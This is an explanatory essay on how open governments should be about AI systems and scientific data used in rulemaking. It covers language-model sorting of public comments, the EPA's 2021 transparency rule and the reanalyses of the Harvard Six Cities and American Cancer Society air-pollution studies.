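# Openness and confidentiality in checking AI systems used for policy

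## What does it mean to open an AI system used for policy?

Suppose a US agency proposes a rule, receives forty thousand comments, and uses a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT or Gemini) to sort them by topic and by whether each writer supports or opposes the rule. One commenter wants to know whether the model sorted them correctly.

Someone checking an agency's use of a language model needs to see the prompt, which is the written instruction staff gave the model, and probably also the labels the model returned and any tests staff ran. Openness in AI systems used for policy concerns how much of this a government should show, to whom and on what conditions. Language models raise the question in a new form, but people have argued over it for decades in regulatory science, which means the studies, data and models that a government relies on when it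 sets a rule.

In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, proposed to make career staff in policy jobs easier to dismiss. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment on the proposal in which the organisation Governing for Impact asked eleven questions about whether and how OPM had used AI to make the rule. That September Government Executive (2025) quoted OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying that the agency was "barely doing anything" with AI, but that public comments were the obvious place to start, since staff "do not need to hand read 40,000 comments". The final rule, OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), reports 40,500 comments, of which about 5 percent were supportive, 1 percent neutral or mixed, and 94 percent opposed. Kupor was describing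 a plan, so none of this is evidence that a model tallied the comments. But readers can't tell from the percentages whether a person or a machine produced them, so somebody has to ask the agency.

All this happens through notice and comment, a procedure that dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites written comments. It has to answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Commenters who think the agency didn't properly consider their comments can sue, and a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

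*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the rulemaking comments that agencies published on regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, and finds roughly 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of rules with organised campaigns behind them account for much of this. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, note that the law is concerned with the substance of the distinct arguments and does not require agencies to weigh volume. So an accurate count of supporters and opponents is the part of a model's work that matters least in court, and the commenter should worry more about whether the model found the arguments.

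### Three uses

Governments use AI in policy work in roughly three ways:

- Sorting and selecting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to label commenters as for, against or neutral on a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report.
- Drafting and reviewing rules. The Department of Transportation has already drafted an aviation rule with AI and plans to draft more with Google's Gemini, as Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* recounts.
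- Producing evidence or forecasts. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to estimate new inmates' potential for misconduct, one of the cases that Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, pick out of the government's own list.

One AI system can do more than one kind of policy work. The Department of Health and Human Services had a tool, since retired, that tagged public comments by topic, sentiment and intent and also wrote first drafts of the summaries. The department's inventory entry for it, *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, describes both jobs in one sentence. Mistakes in selecting also tend to do more harm than mistakes in sorting. Someone may still read a misfiled comment, but an office in the same department has the contractor Palantir scan grant applications for conflict with the administration's policies, and a wrong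 flag there could lose an applicant the grant.

How much an agency should disclose presumably depends on which of these jobs the model did. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose that disclosure should increase as a model's role moves from polishing a text's language to contributing to its substance. That seems right, but comment sorting is hard to place on this scale because it looks clerical, and it used to be. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls, in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, that contractors would photocopy comments, clip them out and file the pieces by category. But sorting is also a matter of substance, because the category a comment is put in affects whether anyone at the agency answers it.

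### What there is to open

For the commenter's purposes, "the AI" in such a case is a chain of nine parts, and the sorting could have gone wrong in any of them.

- The input data: the comments, and the decisions about what counts as one. OPM's 40,500 includes 4,940 submissions that it credited to people who said they were writing on behalf of others. One such comment stood for 3,200.
- The model and its version. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; a hosted model runs only on its vendor's computers, and the vendor can change or withdraw it.
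- The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the prompt for the particular task. The agency or the vendor may have written it.
- The prompt itself, including any list of topics that the model has to choose from.
- The settings, such as "temperature", which governs how much chance enters the choice of each word.
- The outputs: the label for every comment, as the model returned it.
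- Later processing. Someone merges near-duplicate labels, drops form letters and turns the rest into percentages.
- Human review: who read which outputs, and what they changed.
- The evaluations, meaning tests of how well the system does the task, with their test cases, scoring method and results.

Ascher's eleven questions cover much of this list, as well as how the agency bought the system, what data the vendor trained it on, and whether outside contractors were involved in using it.

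Each part can be more or less open. The most open option is full publication. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a federal research laboratory, published the prompts it used to test language models on sorting comments, along with accuracy results. Under disclosure on request, the agency keeps the material in its files until somebody asks for it, usually under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records subject to nine exemptions. Under controlled access, the agency lets named outsiders examine unpublished material if they accept certain conditions. An agency can also withhold material entirely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to release its impact assessments for the AI tools it classes as high-impact, and two groups appealed. One of them, PEER, announced the appeal in *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments*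 (2026).

Openness and confidentiality can also be combined. *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, a Knight Institute essay on algorithms in environmental and health regulation, suggests two options where privacy or trade secrets stand in the way of publishing data. One is to release a sample or an anonymised version with summary statistics. The other is to have an oversight body with full access to the code and data certify the tool.

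An agency could publish its prompt, post the comments with names removed, and let an auditor look at the raw outputs, yet be unable to show anyone the model's parameters because a vendor owns them. Whether a system is open therefore depends on which part is meant and who can see it. An agency can also publish a lot and open almost nothing. The federal list that Sanders and Schneier examined has 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, typically described in a single sentence each, from which a commenter might learn only that a sorting tool exists.

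The Knight Institute essay calls open code and data necessary but not sufficient, because most of the people a rule affects cannot read source code, and a group without money may never get past what it calls a "computational wall".

### Running the analysis again

Suppose the commenter does get hold of the parts. What to do with them depends on the doubt.

Reproduction means running the same analysis again on the same data to see whether the result is the same. It catches miscounts, missing files and tables that do not match the outputs behind them. With a language model, reproduction can only be approximate, because the same model may by chance answer the same question differently on two occasions (Ascher 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*).

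How approximate? Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, took 1,260 real comments on a proposal from the US Department of Agriculture about what food shops must stock if they accept food stamps. They gave four models a prompt with 17 themes that human experts had drawn up in an earlier study, ran it ten times on each model, and compared the results with 150 comments they had labelled by hand. Accuracy on themes hardly moved from run to run: the standard deviation was one to three percentage points, depending on the model. So if the agency's account is honest and the vendor has not changed the model, a reproduction should land close. (The totals can hold steady while individual labels move about underneath, though, and a commenter may well care about one label in particular.)

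Reanalysis means analysing the same data with other methods or assumptions to see whether the result holds. Here the same experiment is much less reassuring. All four models identified support or opposition with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, whatever the wording of the prompt, but they differed much more on themes. When the models were free to name the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 percent of the comments. That figure depends partly on how the researchers grouped labels with different wording, and they concede that they had no principled way to set the cut-off. When the models chose from the experts' list of 17 themes, all four agreed on 29.9 percent of comments, and their accuracy ranged from 41 to 70 percent. This result is probably more reliable because every model used the same set of themes.

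One commenter, a convenience store worker, wrote that requiring a certain number of units on display would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this as a burden on small stores, another as inventory waste, and two as small business impact. None of these labels is wrong, but an agency that answers "small business" concerns in general terms may never address spoilage. Najera and colleagues treat the disagreement as information about the comment, which makes several arguments at once. They want agencies to keep every model's label and have people read the comments where the labels differ.

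This means that a sorting could be reproduced successfully even if most of its themes resulted from the choice of model. It also means that a hostile reanalysis with different themes does not by itself prove the agency wrong. The commenter's question has a fairly definite answer for stance but may not have one for themes. For themes, it is more useful to ask whether a reasonable alternative sorting would have brought up an argument that the agency never answered.

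Replication means testing the same question with new data, which is only partly possible for this kind of work. Once the comment period on a rule closes, there are no new comments, so nobody can replicate a finding about what those particular people argued. An outsider can still replicate the claim that the tool sorts well. Ascher suggests that agencies do something similar by running the model on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the analysis that staff wrote at the time. Najera's results come from one rather technical set of comments, and I would not expect the percentages to be the same for a rule that people are angry about.

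### Two mistakes

An openness requirement obliges an agency either to publish the material behind a decision or to give unpublished material less weight. Whoever writes such a requirement can make two mistakes.

A requirement that is too weak lets unchecked evidence through. When an agency uses a language model to sort comments, its own staff may not have checked the results. Ascher argues that officials should not use a language model where checking its work takes about as much effort as doing the work, and thinks that large comment files may be such a case, since the sure way to verify a summary of ten thousand letters is to read them all. If the staff have not checked the summary and outsiders cannot, it goes unchecked.

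An openness requirement that is too strict excludes sound evidence. The Knight Institute essay gives the example of a model that uses data on structurally related chemicals to predict whether a little-studied chemical is toxic. If some of those data belonged to manufacturers, a rule allowing only fully public analyses would force the agency to discard the prediction, even if it were accurate, and decide about the chemical with less information.

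An outsider can infer little from secrecy about whether an analysis is correct. The balance between these mistakes therefore depends on how often hidden analyses prove wrong when someone finally examines them, whether a check short of publication would have caught the errors, and what the agency would use in place of the evidence it has to drop. A strict rule takes more time if staff would read the comments themselves, but it may leave the commenter worse off if they would skim a few hundred and guess.

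Regulatory science is a useful precedent because Americans have already fought over both mistakes in the long dispute about whether the EPA could base air-pollution rules on studies whose health records were not public. The technical problem is also similar. The Knight Institute essay argues that, in at least some parts of government, AI differs only in degree from the complicated models that agencies have used for decades, which most of the public could not follow either. The two subjects now overlap in places. The National Law Review lists national air-quality standards among the areas where the EPA applies AI.

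The comparison with the air-pollution dispute is weak on the hardest issue in that dispute, the confidentiality of patients' records. Those records contain private facts that people gave to researchers in confidence. A prompt is an official's instruction about how the government will treat the public, and releasing it harms no patient. The prompt can also be what needs checking. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, speaking on the panel that Government Executive covered, worried that officials could tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He was thinking of a short prompt about cancelled humanities grants that a lawsuit brought to light. Anyone with a copy of the prompt could find an instruction like that without statistical training.

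Reanalysis also takes less work with AI systems. Najera and colleagues ran their whole set of comments through models sixty times for one paper, whereas a new study of air pollution and health can take years.

Privacy is still a concern for some AI systems, such as the one behind the prison forecasts, because they use the same kind of records that the air-pollution researchers were protecting. An inmate's file is private, but the definition of misconduct that the system applies to it is the Bureau's own decision.

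## What was the fight over the data behind air-pollution rules?

The fight began with two studies of whether dirty air shortens lives. For the Harvard Six Cities study, Dockery and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other personal risks, they found that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The review *Health effects of ambient air pollution* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.47, so the data are consistent with a death rate 8 to 47 percent higher in Steubenville.

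The American Cancer Society study was much larger. Pope and colleagues (1995) matched about 550,000 adults whom the charity had enrolled in 1982 to pollution readings from 151 metropolitan areas, and counted deaths through 1989. Death rates were about 17 percent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

Both studies share a weakness, which is that the researchers knew how polluted each city was but not what each person breathed. The Harvard team therefore had only six levels of pollution to compare, and cities differ in many ways besides their air. The results depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between people. Anyone who doubted the adjustment needed the individual records, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality when they asked about their health and habits. The files also held dates of death, and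 in a town the size of Portage, an age and a date of death may be enough to identify someone.

In July 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. It capped the annual average at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air and set a daily limit of 65. The annual limit was mainly meant to address harm from years of exposure, and the two cohort studies supplied much of the evidence for that harm. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *American Trucking Associations v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the EPA set the annual limit just below the range of annual averages, 16 to 21 micrograms, in places where studies had found statistically significant results.

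The Clean Air Act does not let the EPA consider cost when it sets these limits, so a company that wanted a looser limit had to dispute the science. Opponents asked for the raw data behind key studies, and the EPA refused.

### The Shelby Amendment and American Trucking

Senator Richard Shelby responded with an amendment to a 1998 spending law that told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make "all data produced under an award" of federal research money available through FOIA, as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology recalled in *Secret Science Reform Act of 2015* (2015). Taken literally, that wording would have covered laboratory notebooks and patient files.

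OMB wrote the detailed terms in 1999 and narrowed them a great deal. They covered only data behind published findings that an agency had used in an action with the force of law. They left out trade secrets and any medical information whose release would invade someone's privacy, and they applied only to new awards. So the amendment gave critics no way into the records of the two cohorts. (Harvard and the Cancer Society did let an independent team reanalyse those records under controlled access, but the records themselves stayed unpublished.)

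The trucking industry, other businesses and several states had meanwhile sued over the 1997 limits. One of their complaints was that the EPA had never obtained and published the data underlying certain studies on confounders, which are other factors, such as a second pollutant or the weather, that might explain the deaths. They wanted agencies to have a general duty to obtain and release the data behind any published study they relied on. They did not say that they had been unable to get the studies, or that the studies lacked peer review.

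The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air standards, rejected this in 2002. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish the data "on which the proposed rule relies", and the court accepted that the agency had relied on the studies, not on their raw data. It also agreed with the EPA that a general duty to obtain and publish raw data would be "impractical and unnecessary". Such data often belong to the investigators, who may have promised participants confidentiality, so the agency would have to do without "much plainly relevant scientific information".

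The ruling settled what the EPA had to do but left open what it could choose to do. It also has the awkward consequence that an agency has no data to publish if it never asks for any. The EPA's lawyer told the court that when the agency did ask investigators for data, it put them in the public record.

This reasoning does not carry over easily to an AI system that an agency runs itself. The EPA could say that it relied on someone else's finished paper, but an agency that uses its own prompt to sort comments produces the labels itself.

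### Two bills and what they would have cost

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, chaired by Lamar Smith, later subpoenaed the data from the studies behind the EPA's air-pollution rules. In March 2014 the agency finished handing over the data it had. It conceded that the files were not enough to replicate the studies and said it had no authority to obtain the rest. The committee complained that the public was left to "blindly trust" the findings behind very expensive regulations.

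The committee's remedy was the Secret Science Reform Act, which the House passed in November 2014 by 237 votes to 190 and again in March 2015. The bill would have barred the EPA from issuing a regulation, risk assessment or guidance document unless all the science behind it was public in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. The HONEST Act, which the House passed in March 2017, had the same central requirement. Neither bill became law.

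Neither bill required the EPA to publish anything. As one supporter said on the House floor (Congressional Record, 2015), the bill "simply prohibits the Agency from relying on nonpublic data". The EPA could comply either by paying to make the data behind the studies it used public or by using fewer studies, and the cost depended almost entirely on which it chose.

The Congressional Budget Office (2015), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, expected the EPA to spend $250 million a year on the 2015 bill, though the bill allowed it $1 million a year. According to the American Geosciences Institute (2015), the estimate assumed $10,000 to $30,000 per study and a 50 percent cut in the number of studies. House Science Committee Democrats, in *House Passes Another Bill to Undermine EPA*, put the number of studies to open at 25,000, which comes to $250 million at $10,000 each.

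Smith called the estimate a misinterpretation and predicted that the true cost would be "minuscule", as E&E News reported in *GOP looks to skirt hefty price tag for 'secret science' bill*. The next official estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's *Honest and Open New EPA Science Treatment (HONEST) Act of 2017* (2017), was only about $5 million over five years.

EPA officials, now working for the Trump administration, had told the budget office that they would spend as little as possible and generally would not publish data for the studies they used. The agency relied on about 50,000 studies a year, and continuing to use that many would have cost at least $100 million a year. For $5 million, it would start from studies that already met the bill's requirements. The budget office expected this to reduce the number of studies it used "significantly" for the first few years.

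So the bill was cheap only if the agency gave up a large share of its evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Administrator Pruitt Ignores EPA Staff Analysis of HONEST Act Costs*, adds that EPA staff had privately estimated the bill would cost more than $250 million a year, and that the office of the Administrator, Scott Pruitt, never passed their analysis to the budget office. The group campaigned against the bill, but the staff's range of $10,000 to $30,000 per study matches the 2015 range.

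### How the 2021 rule worked

With the bills stuck in the Senate, the EPA tried to get there by regulation. Pruitt's proposal came out in April 2018, and his successor, Andrew Wheeler, issued the final version on January 6, 2021, two weeks before the administration left office. The text of EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) sets out a procedure in roughly five steps:

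1. EPA staff gather the relevant studies and judge their quality in the usual way.
2. They decide from the best of these whether the pollutant is harmful. Access to data plays no part here.
3. They pick out the "pivotal science", meaning the dose-response studies that "drive the requirements" of a major rule or an influential assessment. A dose-response study measures how much the harm grows as exposure grows.
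4. They check whether outside experts could get the dose-response data and reanalyse them.
5. They give "greater consideration" to pivotal studies whose data pass this check and "lesser consideration" to the others, with a short explanation.

Controlled access through a secure data centre or an agreement with the researchers satisfied step 4, provided that a qualified expert could see enough to rerun the analysis. Data that were supposed to be public had to be available on the day the EPA proposed the rule. The agency added this condition after commenters pointed out that industry studies might count as public just because someone could request them under FOIA. The EPA's median time for an expedited FOIA request was 493 days.

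The rule used "reanalyze" in an unusual sense, to mean using the same data and methods to see whether a similar result emerged, which is closer to reproduction as defined earlier. The rule gave extra weight to studies that were open to such a check, but it did not require anyone to carry one out.

The EPA did not put a number on "lesser" weight. It listed nine factors for staff to consider, including the study's quality compared with the open ones, how far the conclusion depended on it, and whether other evidence supported it. The agency's example was that a high-quality closed study might still outrank a mediocre open one. But if two studies were about equally good, the open one took precedence. For fine particles, the rule would have affected the choice of a numerical limit, which was the subject of the 1997 lawsuit, but not the finding that the particles are harmful.

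The Administrator could also exempt a study and restore its full weight, on any of five grounds:

- technical or other barriers made sharing the data infeasible;
- the data dated from before January 6, 2021;
- release would break laws on privacy, business secrets or national security;
- a third party had already validated the results by reanalysis;
- the nine factors justified full consideration.

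The Harvard and Cancer Society studies could have qualified for an exemption on age alone. But exemptions were at the Administrator's discretion, so a political appointee would have decided, case by case, whether old cohort studies kept their weight. Some commenters wanted the EPA's career scientists or outside advisers to have a formal role in the decision. Wheeler's EPA replied that the Administrator was the right person to decide, and added a requirement to explain each decision in writing.

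All this was milder than what Pruitt had proposed, though a supplementary proposal in 2020 widened the scope before the final rule cut it back.

| | April 2018 proposal | March 2020 supplement | January 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Dose-response data and models | All data and models | Dose-response data only |
| Decisions covered | Major regulations | Major regulations and influential scientific assessments | Same as 2020 |
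| Pivotal study with closed data | EPA may not use it | Two options: exclude it, or give it less weight | Less weight |
| Controlled access | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
| Exemptions | Where compliance is impracticable | Where compliance is impracticable, including for older data | Five listed grounds, with written reasons |
| Legal authority | Environmental statutes | "Housekeeping" authority | "Housekeeping" authority |

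Housekeeping authority is the power of a department's head to regulate its internal business, such as staff, records and property. The EPA added it to the rule's legal bases in May 2018 and eventually relied on it alone. This probably looked safer than relying on the environmental statutes. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to use criteria that "accurately reflect the latest scientific knowledge", which would be hard to use as a basis for giving less weight to good studies. But housekeeping authority covers only procedural rules, so the EPA had to argue that its rule was a matter of internal procedure.

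### What each side said

Among the supporters, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology argued that transparency and reproducibility are basic to science. It pointed out that President Obama's own science adviser had told it in 2012 that data behind regulatory decisions should be public. It also quoted John Graham, a former head of the White House's regulatory review office, who said that when an agency merely declares a substance hazardous, the stigma can reduce a company's sales and bring lawsuits. If the company's scientists cannot see the data, he said, they have no good way to tell whether the declaration is valid.

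Wheeler's EPA argued that outside experts with the data could find errors and test other assumptions, which peer reviewers do not normally do. It quoted a scientific paper's line that "Transparency is superior to trust". To show how poorly voluntary sharing works, it cited a group of researchers who got both data and code for only 44 percent of 204 computational papers in the journal *Science*, even though the journal required authors to share them. This is fair evidence that data are hard to get, but not that the closed studies were wrong, which is what most critics wanted the EPA to show.

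A few commenters thought both options in the 2020 supplement were too weak. They preferred the 2018 text because they thought privacy should not take priority over transparency.

Opponents mostly said they favoured open data too. The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and three other journal publishers wrote in a joint statement that reviewers can assess a study whose data must stay confidential, and that discarding relevant studies for failing a rigid openness test would make decisions worse. The presidents of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that the 2018 proposal would "threaten" the credibility of regulatory science. Other critics told the EPA that several independent studies that agree are better evidence than one study rerun, and that rerunning a badly designed study does not improve it. They added that laboratories had lost or discarded the data behind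 many older studies, and that weaker rules would do the most harm to poor and minority communities near sources of pollution.

The EPA's own Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, was quoted both for and against the rule. In the final rule, the agency said the board's letter of April 2020 recognised the importance of the rule and its purpose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), quoted the board's comments that the proposal offered "minimal justification" for calling existing practice inadequate, and that it was "inconsistent with the scientific method", which needs all credible data. Both quotations seem fair, since the board supported the aim but objected to the means. Its comments were on the 2020 version, which might still have excluded closed studies altogether.

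People disagreed over what to do with a good study whose records nobody can release, though hardly anyone defended secrecy for its own sake. Wheeler wanted to give such studies less weight. The EPA insisted that this would not favour industry because the rule applied to every study, regardless of who paid for it or what it found.

### Why the rule lasted 26 days

The Environmental Defense Fund and two Montana groups sued on January 11, 2021. They first challenged the rule's effective date. A substantive rule, one that binds people or determines outcomes, normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, but the EPA had made this one effective at once, on January 6. An agency can postpone a rule while a lawsuit is pending only if the rule is not yet in force, so the new administration could not use this remedy, which would have been its quickest.

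To sue, the groups had to show harm. They pointed to member scientists who worked with confidential health data and had federal research grant applications due in February. A former National Institutes of Health official testified that research the EPA would discount was unlikely to get funding. The court therefore took seriously the possibility that the rule would affect which studies scientists did next, as well as how the EPA weighed existing ones.

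On January 27 Chief Judge Brian Morris ruled that the EPA had issued a substantive rule, not a procedural one. A procedural rule tells officials how to go about their work, but the EPA had left to later guidance how staff would designate pivotal studies, document access to data or handle exemptions. The rule instead decided in advance how much certain evidence would count. Officials had been free to give a closed study whatever weight they thought it deserved, but the rule said they "shall" give it less. Morris compared the case with one from 2003, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had issued a binding rule when it announced that it would no longer consider certain studies on human subjects.

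He overstated one point when he wrote that the EPA could not consider some closed studies at all without an exemption. The text let it consider any of them, but with less weight. His conclusion doesn't seem to depend on this, since automatically giving closed studies less weight also takes the judgement away from officials.

The government's lawyers had already conceded in a footnote that a substantive rule would have no legal basis, because housekeeping authority supports only procedural rules. Morris's order only moved the effective date to February 5. But the concession left little to defend, and on January 31 the EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to strike down its own rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana granted the unopposed request on February 1, before the rule could lawfully take effect. The agency later deleted the text from the federal code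 in a notice also titled *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions*.

The court never decided whether it is sensible to give closed studies less weight, or whether the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to do so. Wheeler's EPA had planned separate rules under each environmental statute, which would have raised the question directly. The question remains open. Executive Order 14303 of May 2025 now promotes open data across the whole government.

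### Fine particles since then

The most recent disputes over fine particles have been about issues other than access to data. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles in its cost-benefit analyses of rules. Those values had come largely from cohort studies like the two from the 1990s. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, and did not give the closed records as its reason. Evidently an administration can rely less on such studies without an openness requirement.

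The EPA tightened the limit itself in 2024, lowering the annual standard from 12 to 9 micrograms, and industry groups and a coalition of states sued. In November 2025 the agency, now under the second Trump administration, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the standard down. The court refused and unanimously upheld the standard on June 26, 2026. The Montana court had agreed to a similar request in 2021, but it had already ruled on the main issue and no one objected.

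According to Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the challengers argued that the EPA had to review all the science thoroughly before revising a limit outside its five-year schedule, and that it should have considered cost and whether states could meet the limit. They also argued that the EPA had let climate and environmental justice influence the decision, and that it had not explained or supported the new number well enough. The court rejected all of these arguments, none of which was about access to the underlying data.

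## What did outsiders find when they got the data?

In July 2000, the Health Effects Institute published a reanalysis by a team of outsiders who had examined the closed records of both cohorts. The institute is a nonprofit that gets half its core funding from the EPA and half from the world's motor vehicle industry. The House first voted to bar the EPA from using closed studies fourteen years later.

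### The reanalysis of 2000

Accounts differ on who asked for it. Krewski, Jerrett and colleagues (2009) write in *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study* that Harvard and the Cancer Society asked for it. The institute's statement at the front of the same volume names the EPA, Congress and industry. Both may be true, since the researchers were under a good deal of pressure by then.

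The institute's board appointed an expert panel, chaired by a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel held an open international competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The EPA, industry and Congress supported the project but did not choose the analysts. A separate panel reviewed the results. According to the National Research Council's *Access to Research Data in the 21st Century* (2002), the work on the Six Cities study took two and a half years and cost about $1 million.

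Harvard could not simply post the files. Besides their promises to participants, the researchers had assured the states that only research staff would see the death certificates. They tried removing names and other identifying details, but anyone repeating the analysis would still need each person's age, sex, and place and date of death. Douglas Dockery, who led the 1993 paper, tested whether that was safe. He took one man's details, looked up newspaper obituaries for that city and day online, and quickly identified him.

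The team worked under a data use agreement, which gave them the full records and made them liable for any leak. Daniel Greenbaum, the institute's president, told a workshop that he didn't think he had known when he signed that the penalty was a $250,000 fine. The workshop summary, the National Academies' *Principles and Obstacles for Sharing Data from Environmental Health Research* (2016), also records his view that nobody could properly replicate these studies from de-identified files, because the files would leave out where people lived.

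Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and reran the original calculations. In the Cancer Society data, they found a death rate 18 percent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted, compared with 17 percent in the 1995 paper. Even a critic, the epidemiologist James Enstrom, quotes the 18 percent figure, with a confidence interval of 9 to 26 percent, in *Response to Criticism of “Fine Particulate Matter and Total Mortality”* (2018). For the Six Cities study, the National Research Council reports that the reanalysis found the data to be of high quality and essentially confirmed the conclusions.

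Then the team changed the assumptions, and some of the answers moved:

- Education. The risk from fine particles fell as people's schooling rose, which a single national ratio hides.
- Sulphur dioxide. This gas, which comes largely from burning coal, seemed to have a more robust link to deaths than sulphate particles did. If the gas is doing some of the harm, a limit on particles is partly aimed at the wrong pollutant.
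- Spatial patterns. The standard model treats each person's risk of death as independent, but people who live near one another tend to have similar risks. When the team allowed for this, the pollution effect became smaller and less certain.

The link held up in all three tests, and the team continued its work. By 2009, with 18 years of deaths to analyse and better spatial models, Krewski and colleagues found that adding neighbourhood income, schooling and similar factors slightly raised the estimated effect. The education pattern was less certain than before, and it was reversed for heart disease caused by poor blood supply. The question of sulphur dioxide remained unresolved. The institute's reviewers wanted to see particles and a gas in the same model, but the team answered that most gases had too few monitors for that.

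The National Research Council also warns that opponents of a rule can use a reanalysis to delay it, and that nobody can do one without the original investigators' cooperation. The team did not stay independent of those investigators, since C. Arden Pope, lead author of the 1995 Cancer Society paper, co-authored the 2009 study.

### Enstrom's rival analysis

Enstrom, by contrast, got the Cancer Society data without the Society's cooperation. In 2013 the Society refused to comply with a House subpoena for the data, then declined to work with him and three other researchers. The Health Effects Institute turned down the analyses he proposed. He eventually obtained an early, de-identified copy from a source he does not name.

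In *Fine Particulate Matter and Total Mortality in Cancer Prevention Study Cohort Reanalysis* (2017), Enstrom reported no significant relationship between fine particles and deaths from 1982 to 1988. The next year he sent the paper to the EPA to support Pruitt's proposed openness rule (Enstrom, 2018).

The Society replied that it could not confirm that the data came from its cohort. Enstrom answered that the totals matched the Society's published ones, and that the file agreed with his records of people he had personally enrolled in 1982. His copy also produced the familiar positive result when he used the familiar pollution figures, which supports his case.

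The original analysis used a median fine-particle level for each city, taken from an older compilation. Enstrom used averages that the EPA had published in 1986 from its Inhalable Particulate Network. The two sets can differ a lot. For Fresno, California, the median is 10.3 micrograms and the network average is 18.4. He ran the same model with each set on the same 195,215 people and 11,221 deaths. The estimated rise in the death rate for every extra 10 micrograms was 8.2 percent with the original medians and 2.5 percent with the network averages, and the second estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

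In his 2017 paper, Enstrom faulted Krewski's team for never testing other sources of pollution data. He later found that they had done so in their 2000 report, using a second set of averages that were mostly identical to his. The table puts both sides' results on the same scale; the first two rows convert the team's figures from a pollution difference of 24.5 micrograms.

| Analysts | Pollution figures | Places | Rise in death rate per 10 micrograms (95% interval) |
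|---|---|---|---|
| Krewski's team, 2000 | Original medians | 50 cities | 7.0% (3.6 to 9.9) |
| Krewski's team, 2000 | Second set of averages | 63 cities | 4.7% (2.4 to 7.4) |
| Enstrom | Original medians | 50 counties | 8.2% (3.9 to 12.8) |
| Enstrom | Second set of averages | 58 counties | 2.4% (−1.3 to 6.1) |

Both sides got a smaller effect when they swapped the pollution figures. They still differ on how much smaller, and that difference must come from something other than those figures.

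*Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*, the 2017 reply by Pope, Krewski and colleagues, offers several possible explanations. Enstrom had fewer people, fewer deaths and a shorter follow-up than any earlier analysis of the cohort, and he adjusted for fewer personal risks. He also had no addresses for participants, so he assigned them to counties using the codes of the volunteers who had recruited them. Some volunteers lived in a different area or even a different state from the people they recruited. Putting people in the wrong county usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Enstrom counters that at least 90 percent of the participants under Steubenville's code lived in the right county.

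These weaknesses probably help to explain why Enstrom's 2.4 percent is lower than the team's 4.7 percent. They can't explain why his own estimate drops when he changes only the pollution figures, because both runs used the same people and codes. Pope and his co-authors respond only weakly to this point. They object that he gave no evidence that his pollution data were the best, and no measure of which set fitted the deaths better. That is fair, but they did not report such a comparison on the early data either. The original medians had problems too. Enstrom quotes the 2000 audit as finding that the documentation for the summary pollution figures "has been lost", and that the sources did not make clear whether they were means or medians.

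Enstrom wrongly treats a non-significant result as evidence of no deaths. His interval on the second set of averages runs up to 6.1 percent and includes the team's estimate. He also reports almost no effect outside five Ohio Valley states, and none in California. For the four California counties in the original study, he estimated that the death rate was 13 percent lower for every extra 10 micrograms, and a special analysis by Krewski in 2010 gave the same figure. Dirty air is unlikely to have protected Californians, so four counties are probably too few to measure the effect reliably. With all eleven California counties that had network data, Enstrom's estimate was close to zero.

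The later evidence favours the original researchers. By 2015 they had followed 670,000 members of the cohort and recorded 237,000 deaths, about fifteen times as many deaths as Enstrom had, and they estimated pollution at people's home addresses. All eleven exposure estimates they tried gave a positive association, and the best-fitting ones gave larger risks. Pope and colleagues also point to similar results from other cohorts in the United States, Canada and Europe. Enstrom did show that the early estimate depended on pollution figures that nobody could fully trace. Those figures were never confidential, so an openness rule aimed at health records would not have settled the argument.

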